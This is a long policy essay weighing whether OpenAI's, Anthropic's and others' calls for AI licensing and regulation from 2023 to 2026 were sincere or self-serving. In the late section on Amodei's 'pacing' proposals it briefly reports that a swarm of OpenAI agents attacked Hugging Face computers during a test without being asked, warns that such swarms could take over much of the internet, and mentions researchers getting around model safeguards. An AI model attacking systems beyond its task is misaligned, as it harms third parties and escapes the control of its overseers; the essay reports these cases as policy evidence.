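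Altman's other investments were much larger. GeekWire reported that he confirmed owning about a third of Helion, a fusion company that hopes to sell electricity to OpenAI and Microsoft. Court documents valued the stake at about $1.65 billion in late 2025. *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* also lists a $600 million stake in the payments company Stripe and investments in Reddit and the chip company Cerebras, all of which had deals with OpenAI. Altman said he had disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. Until 2024 he also legally owned OpenAI's startup fund. Former director Helen Toner said that year that he had not told the board, while OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said he had no financial interest in the fund.

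These investments gave Altman reasons to want OpenAI to prosper, but not all of them gave him a reason to want licensing. Helion would profit from anyone's demand for electricity, and licensing that slowed data center construction would reduce that demand. Cerebras sells chips to many developers and had released open models of its own. Y Combinator owns stakes in thousands of startups, some of which hoped to compete with OpenAI. An investor with this portfolio would probably gain more from a large AI industry than from a small, protected one.

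Altman might have expected to receive shares later. In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to give him equity as part of a restructuring, and Bloomberg reported that the company was discussing a 7 percent stake. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had discussed the idea but had not settled on a figure, and Altman told employees there was no plan to give him a giant stake. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, and at the trial the following May he still denied having a direct stake. The discussions also came more than a year after the hearing, so they are poor evidence of what he expected when he asked for licensing.

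A chief executive can want to defeat a competitor without owning shares. Altman wanted to beat Google in 2015, when he was proposing a nonprofit. He may have wanted power, fame or the chance to decide how the technology developed, and in 2023 he had investors and employees who cared about OpenAI's value. Brockman and Sutskever wondered about his motives during the negotiations of 2017, when they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it affect your political goals?" Altman explained in court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

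A large stake would not have proved that Altman wanted licensing for the money, either. Ng and Andreessen had investments that would gain from weaker rules, and they may still have believed what they said about licensing. Altman's stake would be useful evidence if his position had changed when his holdings did, but the public record of his holdings is too incomplete to test this. The episode does make "no equity" less convincing as a sign that he was disinterested. He volunteered it to Senator Kennedy while discussing how to regulate his own company. That fits the theory that he wanted goodwill, but only weakly, because Kennedy had asked him about money.

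### The missing documents from 2023

Neither the founders' emails from 2015 and 2016 nor the press accounts of Altman's testimony contain a statement that OpenAI wanted licensing in order to exclude competitors, but this is weak evidence about its motives. Musk had left the board five years before the Senate hearing, so his emails with Altman are unlikely to explain a 2023 proposal. Drafts of Altman's testimony, messages among OpenAI's policy staff and the company's conversations with Microsoft that spring would be much more informative, but they have not become public.

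Musk's lawyers had a strong motive to embarrass Altman, and they used his Senate testimony to challenge his statement about equity, according to The Mendocino Voice. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and neither side needed to establish why the company had asked for licensing. The parties also chose some of what the public has seen. OpenAI itself published several of the emails in a post arguing that Musk had wanted the company to make a profit. The absence of an incriminating document is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but nobody had asked it to decide why Altman wanted a licensing agency.

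The trial gave reasons to be careful with Altman's account of his motives. Sutskever, Toner, the former director Tasha McCauley and the former chief technology officer Mira Murati all testified that he misled or deceived people at OpenAI. According to Lopatto (2026), Molo listed others who had called him a liar or a schemer, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic. Altman disagreed with his former colleagues and said he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright with him. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that Altman's lawyers objected in a filing to allegations they considered unsupported. Some of the accusers were also his competitors. Still, the dispute makes his 2015 blog post more valuable as evidence than anything he has said about his motives since the accusation began.

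Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that in the summer of 2023 Sutskever, who had just co-signed OpenAI's plan for an international authority over superintelligence, told a group of researchers that the company would build a bunker before it released AGI. Somebody who only wanted to impress Congress would have had no reason to say this to his own staff. The remark is fairly strong evidence that Sutskever was sincere, but weak evidence about the plan's other two signatories.

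### The leaders of the other companies

Dario Amodei's concern also predates his company. Altman thanked him "especially" for reading drafts of the 2015 posts, six years before Anthropic existed. That doesn't show he agreed with them, but he was clearly discussing these dangers early. In 2016, while at Google, he was a lead writer of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed research on preventing accidents but no new laws. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, came closer to the company's later policy. It proposed that governments build the ability to measure what AI systems could do. Anthropic had no product at the time, and it was still asking for better measurement in 2023. This consistency is moderate evidence that it was sincere about testing.

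DeepMind's founders were worried even earlier. Shane Legg, who founded it with Hassabis and Suleyman, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Yet in 2023 Google argued against a department of AI, while Suleyman, by then at Inflection, wanted licenses. Early fear of AI evidently does not lead everyone to the same policy, so even if Altman's fear is real, it does not by itself explain why he chose licensing over the alternatives.

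Microsoft has the weakest record of early support for regulation among the companies that asked for licenses. Brad Smith called for government regulation of facial recognition in 2018, when Microsoft was already selling it, so the company was willing to ask for rules on its own products well before ChatGPT. But Smith was worried about bias and surveillance, and he did not propose licensing powerful general-purpose models. Microsoft proposed that only after it had invested billions in OpenAI and Altman had testified. The timing is equally consistent with an attempt to protect the investment and with sincere belief in OpenAI's warnings.

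## Did the companies back binding rules when they became likely?

A company's response to a specific proposed rule is better evidence of what it wanted than a general call for regulation, because the company has to decide whether to accept the expense of that rule. Congress never offered OpenAI the license that Altman requested in May 2023. The closest available evidence is how OpenAI responded to the European Union's AI law, two California bills, and later requests from officials in Washington for its views. None of these would have created the license he described, so someone could sincerely support licensing and still oppose the EU law or the California bills.

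### The European AI Act

The European Union was already drafting its AI Act when Altman testified. The draft would have required makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and show before sale that their systems met the law's requirements. Some lawmakers wanted to count general-purpose models like GPT-3 as high-risk whatever people used them for.

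In June 2023 TIME reported, citing documents it had obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI told officials in a September 2022 paper that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. It gave their makers a separate, shorter list of duties, an approach that OpenAI told TIME it supported.

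The dates weaken critics' charge of hypocrisy. OpenAI wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing, and in both the paper and the hearing it held that existing models did not need the strictest rules. The lobbying also fits badly with a plan to exclude competitors, because the duties OpenAI opposed, high-risk rules for every general-purpose model, would have been hardest on small developers. It fits the goodwill reading better, since OpenAI privately sought lighter rules for the product it was selling and then publicly asked for strict rules on models that did not exist.

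More awkwardly for Altman, he told reporters in London about a week after the May hearing that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the act. He withdrew the threat within days.

The final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 exceeded the EU threshold. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code on how to comply, while Meta refused. The signatures are only weak evidence of sincerity, because the law imposed the duties whether or not a company signed. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that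 enforcement began in August 2026 and that within a month the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies.

### The comment on open weights

In early 2024 the NTIA, to which OpenAI had suggested licensing in June 2023, asked what the government should do about models whose weights anyone can download. This was a good opportunity for a company to seek legal limits on open-weight rivals, but OpenAI's response in March (OpenAI, 2024) did not ask the government to restrict anyone's releases. It said OpenAI expected the best American AI industry to include both open weights and paid access to closed models.

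OpenAI proposed a standard of conduct under which developers of models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe. If the risk was high, they should put safeguards in place before release. The standard applied equally to open and closed models. OpenAI said developers of cheaper models should not have to do such assessments, which could take up much of a small training budget and have a "chilling effect on innovation and competition". Critics of licensing had made the same argument about fixed costs against OpenAI a year earlier.

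The cost threshold would have exempted most open-weight developers, and OpenAI's own next models would have been the first to meet it. At $2 per chip-hour, the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published four months later, would cost about $53 million. Adding experiments and failed attempts, at the upper end of the usual range, would raise that to about $210 million, so the model might or might not have needed an assessment. By the same upper estimate, DeepSeek-V3 would cost less than $20 million.

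Two passages in OpenAI's comment could still create extra work or delays for open-weight developers. OpenAI wanted testers to fine-tune an open model in the ways a malicious person might. It also noted that these developers may be unable to rely on safeguards around the model, because users can remove them. If a future model were severely dangerous, society might have to prepare before its release, for instance by screening DNA orders more thoroughly or giving power companies early access to the model so they could strengthen their defenses, and this could take years. But OpenAI offered this as advice to developers and did not ask for an agency to enforce it.

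OpenAI acknowledged both commercial and safety reasons for keeping its own models closed. When it began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it said that revenue would help pay for research and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it kept the weights. By 2024, it had worked with Microsoft to cut off hackers working for foreign governments who were using GPT-4 and an earlier model. This would have been impossible if the hackers had been running their own copies.

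OpenAI did not mention licensing or registration in the comment. It said it would "strongly support" the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models, and wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to say how likely catastrophic risks were. The NTIA had asked a narrower question than in 2023, so the omission does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had changed its mind. Still, the comment is strong evidence that by early 2024 OpenAI was not trying to outlaw open-weight competitors. It also somewhat supports the goodwill reading, because OpenAI's request became milder when the government asked about a specific policy.

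### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came close to the ideal test, a bill that puts real duties on the largest developers and exempts nearly everyone else. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A startup that fine-tuned such a model for less than $10 million would not have become responsible for it. Covered developers would have had to:

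- write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control;
- take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The state's attorney general could sue violators, but no developer needed permission to train or release a model. According to Epoch's figures, neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3.1 405B would have been large enough to be covered.

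OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener that August. It argued that the federal government should regulate risks to national security, and that state rules would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. This was consistent with Altman's request in 2023 for a federal agency. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passing and, as Wiener pointed out in his reply, OpenAI did not criticize any particular provision. In March OpenAI had recommended that developers of very expensive models assess catastrophic risks and add safeguards before release. SB 1047 would have made much of this compulsory, enforced through audits and lawsuits. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained publicly that Altman had called for regulation and then opposed it when it was actually proposed.

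OpenAI preferred to cooperate voluntarily with the federal institute. Earlier that month, Senator Warren's office (2024) had asked Altman in a letter whether the agreement he was negotiating would let the institute "delay or halt the release of a model". A licensing agency would have had that power, which a voluntary testing partner lacks. The letter also cited a report that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. If the report is accurate, it is a reason to doubt internal safety reviews that nobody outside can enforce.

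Anthropic was more supportive, but only after helping to weaken the bill. In July it asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and they largely agreed. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this. A year earlier he had asked the US Senate for compulsory tests before release, which would have meant more enforcement in advance than Anthropic was now requesting.

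Google and Meta objected to SB 1047. Meta objected mainly because a developer that released open weights could be sued over what strangers did with its model. Microsoft seems to have stayed formally neutral and said it preferred a federal law, though it had earlier called licensing "indispensable". Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it regulated models by size and cost and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

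OpenAI's opposition is moderate evidence that its concern was not sincere, because the company proposed nothing of similar strength instead. The opposition doesn't help distinguish between the two cynical readings, since both predict that a company would resist a bill like this one.

### Altman returns to the Senate

In 2023, Altman asked for an agency that would license powerful AI models and make them pass safety tests before release. On May 8, 2025, he testified to Congress for the first time in two years, at a hearing on how to stay ahead of China. The Washington Post reported that he rejected a requirement for government approval before the release of powerful AI, saying it would be "disastrous" for America's lead. When Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, asked how close China was, Altman said that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". He wanted "sensible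 regulation" that "does not slow us down".

Altman talked about safety dozens of times at his 2023 hearing and hardly mentioned it at his 2025 hearing, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*. OpenAI had changed too. Goldman notes that about half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales by the time of the 2025 hearing.

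If Altman had wanted licensing mainly to keep competitors out, he should have wanted it more in 2025, when DeepSeek was giving away models better than GPT-4. A defender of that theory can answer that an American license would no longer have worked, because it could not bind a company in China, and OpenAI would have waited for approval while DeepSeek published. That answer is plausible, but the theory then predicts support for licensing when rivals are American and opposition when they are Chinese, and nobody stated it that way in 2023.

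Altman's testimony at the two hearings is easier to explain as an effort to win the senators' goodwill. In 2023 they regretted having left social media unregulated, and he proposed a regulatory agency for AI. In 2025 they wanted to beat China, and he told them that requiring government approvals would get in the way. Both times he agreed with the people asking the questions. However, he had already warned in 2023 that an agency might let China move ahead, so he did not invent that concern for Cruz's 2025 hearing.

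### OpenAI publishes weights again

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger one was clearly more capable than GPT-4. No American law required OpenAI to do anything before the release, but the company followed the advice in its 2024 comment. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the level OpenAI classed as high risk.

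Competition evidently influenced the decision. In January, days after a new DeepSeek model had alarmed American investors, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. The company gave away weaker models, which drew programmers to its technology, while keeping its strongest models closed and selling access to them. Sernau had recommended a similar strategy to Google in his 2023 memo.

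OpenAI would have been foolish to publish open weights if it wanted the law to forbid them. If Congress had set a fixed licensing threshold at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI would have needed a license for this release and might have struggled to get one that allowed publication. But the release came more than two years after the hearing, under pressure that did not exist in 2023, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's interests in 2025 than of what Altman wanted when he first testified.

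### California's SB 53

After the veto, Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations) to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow their own plans. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report safety concerns. The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to block a release.

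Anthropic endorsed the bill about three weeks before it became law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei lists it with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among several transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. The endorsement is good evidence that Anthropic was not trying to exclude startups, since the revenue threshold exempted them but not Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that the company would accept a sacrifice, because Anthropic already published a safety plan of the kind the law requires, and a company with mixed motives would also support a bill that required what it already did.

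OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or an agreement with the federal testing center, which would have spared OpenAI a separate set of duties. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased that the law made room for federal standards, and Meta called it a positive step. Technology trade groups had opposed the bill. That same summer Brockman, OpenAI's president, became a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state AI laws. The venture firm of Marc Andreessen, who had accused OpenAI's leaders of wanting a cartel, was also a major donor.

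If OpenAI had hoped to exclude startups, Brockman would not have donated to the same cause as the investors who fund them. But his donations also make it hard to argue that OpenAI's leaders were simply waiting for a reasonable bill.

### Honest reasons to change position

People may change their views on regulation for good reasons, and four of them could apply here.

New evidence about risk explains Anthropic's record better than OpenAI's. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real threats. He argues that transparency would provide the evidence for a better law. By 2026 he was convinced that the risks had arrived because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. This account is reasonable,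 but it does not mention that he asked the Senate for mandatory tests in July 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) links to that testimony as an example of the "well-considered regulation" that Anthropic had advocated.

At the 2023 hearing, Altman gave two examples of abilities that should require a license, one of which was helping to create novel biological agents. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats. Three months later, Altman opposed government approval before release, even though the danger he had named was closer than before. He may have thought that OpenAI's own safeguards were good enough.

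Competition from China better explains OpenAI's change of position. When Altman first testified, no Chinese developer had a model close to GPT-4. By May 2025 DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could train an excellent model cheaply, and a slow American agency would have damaged America's lead. But that is as much a reason to want a fast agency with a narrow remit as to want no agency.

The change of government also matters. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on his first day in office in 2025, and a company may stop asking for a law it has no chance of getting. That would explain silence about licensing, but not why Altman called prior approval disastrous, unless he was also trying to please the new administration.

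A company can support regulation while objecting to a particular bill. Anthropic seems to have done this with SB 1047. It listed its objections, got most of the changes it wanted, and then viewed the bill favorably. OpenAI objected mainly to a state regulating AI.

### The return of the calls

By 2025 critics had shifted their attention from OpenAI to Anthropic. In October David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted small firms. This is a good answer about SB 53, which Anthropic had promoted more than any other such law then in force or close to it, but it doesn't settle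 whether Anthropic hoped to shape stricter laws later.

Stricter proposals came in 2026. In his June essay, Amodei said it was time to move from transparency to binding rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would have to test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The government could "block or deter" the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The testers could work for an agency or for government-authorized private bodies much like those Ball had proposed. The law would also guard against political favoritism.

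In September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should deliberately slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers belonging to Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked it to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

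1. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

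He also wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. That year, he told the Senate that a substantial slowdown "may be a necessary outcome" of strict standards.

Altman agreed within hours, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Mills reports that on September 21 OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. Such standards are milder than a license or a speed limit, since they can describe how to test a model without giving anyone the power to stop its release. At the end of the month, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

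The companies made new proposals on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of development. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training as well as release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The idea resembles the annual limit on capability that OpenAI's founders suggested in May 2023.

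Some of what Amodei asked for would be expensive for his own company, Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, and that a company that complied should still be liable for harm if it had failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI, by contrast, had wanted federal rules partly to avoid state ones. Amodei also reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. Accepting a delay while ahead of its competitors is better evidence of sincerity than any essay, though outsiders can't tell how much of the delay had other causes.

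### An exemption from antitrust law

Competing companies generally cannot agree to slow the improvement of their products, so Amodei asked the government to mediate or to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Mills quotes him. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already proposed a related exemption in the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let AI companies share information about threats, and its sponsors say price-fixing would remain banned.

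An exemption is easier to abuse than a license in one respect, because it lets competitors talk to each other, whereas a licensing agency makes its own decisions about them. Competitors discussing when a model is safe to release are also discussing when a new product will reach the market. The bill also has a more specific commercial attraction, because one of the threats it covers is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. Distillation can copy dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, but it also helps low-cost rivals catch up.

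In 2023, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, called talk of catastrophe a distraction. According to Mills, he later called the leaders' proposals a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" labs set the rules for everyone. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning a joint standards body, which critics fear will leave out open-weight developers. That worry is as reasonable as the 2023 worry that incumbents would shape an agency's tests.

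A limit on the pace of progress is harder to explain as an attempt to block competitors. It restricts the leaders first, and a company a few months behind could use the delay to catch up. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was about three months behind, close to the longest wait Amodei proposed. The leaders would benefit only if the law also slowed the developers behind them, or if customers and investors rewarded them for caution.

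### The return of the charge

Sacks, who by late 2026 was co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture", VandeHei and Allen report. He wrote that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, but that those costs would be too high for the many small custom models businesses were building. This objection is weak against a law with a high compute threshold, because a hospital training a small model from scratch would never come near 10^26 operations. It is strong if the law counts the original model's training compute toward the threshold for anyone who later modifies it, as the Hawley and Blumenthal bill of 2025 did.

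Several critics no longer claimed that the danger was imaginary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure could make AI more dangerous. But he did not want the industry to police itself, and he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both men could hold these positions even if they accepted that Amodei was sincere.

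Writing from the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, preferred the term "regulatory robbery". He argued that an industry doesn't need to capture rules it created. His account fits 2026 better than 2023, when OpenAI left nearly all the details to Congress. By October 2026 Anthropic had drafted its own bill.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, said OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing something "very dangerous" that could create an oligopoly that controlled government policy. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* notes that he is a proud investor in Anthropic. He would presumably profit if Anthropic gained a protected market, which makes his accusation more credible than those of most investors in 2023. But his firm, 8VC, also invests in other technology companies, some of which might have to follow the rules.

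In December VandeHei and Allen disagreed with the accusers. They wrote that most businesses have fought limits on competition, so when AI companies beg for limits, "Maybe we should believe them." That is too quick, because some businesses have asked for limits on competition whenever the limits fell mainly on others. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted their column and added one sentence saying that the companies might just want to block new competitors. Neither piece offered a way to tell a sincere request for regulation from an attempt to block competitors.

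The political situation fits the goodwill reading, because a company can safely ask for a law that it does not expect to pass. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found little enthusiasm outside Anthropic for Amodei's latest proposals. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were still no new laws. But Anthropic has also drafted legislation, promised substantial money for its proposals and let evaluators in without being required to.

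### Whether anyone still asks for licensing

Anthropic comes closest to backing a license, although it does not use the word. Its draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. A license would make a company wait for the government's approval, whereas this bill would let it go ahead unless the government proved its case in court. That removes most of the burden of delay. Neely notes that much would depend on the meaning of "imminent", and that Anthropic had not published the full text.

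The November plan goes further because it would let the government block training as well as release. A government that can forbid both after compulsory tests has nearly all the power of a licensing agency. The remaining difference is that a company would need approval under licensing, but under this plan it could proceed after the tests unless the government blocked it.

OpenAI has moved away from licensing and then partly back. In June 2026, Altman urged Congress to reject mandatory approvals before release. By the end of November, he wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing a threshold. This would effectively be a license if a government judged the proof, but closer to self-regulation if the companies judged it for each other. Mustafa Suleyman, who had supported licenses at Inflection and now runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that there was "no path forward without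 regulation", which is much less specific than what he had asked for in 2023.

At his first hearing, Altman had proposed licensing models that nobody had yet built. In 2026 the companies were describing dangers they had seen in their own systems. Amodei's plan would restrict how a company uses a model internally, which the 2023 proposals barely touched. Anthropic, which led the race, was now the most insistent advocate, and open-weight models had become much stronger competitors than the copies of LLaMA had been. The leaders therefore had better evidence of danger and more to gain from holding back their rivals.

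Meanwhile, the Trump administration had built something like a licensing system without a law. Its executive order in June made cooperation voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the resulting framework "de facto" licensing and complained in October that the government had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Also in June, the Commerce Department imposed an actual license requirement. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), it told Anthropic that the company needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights.
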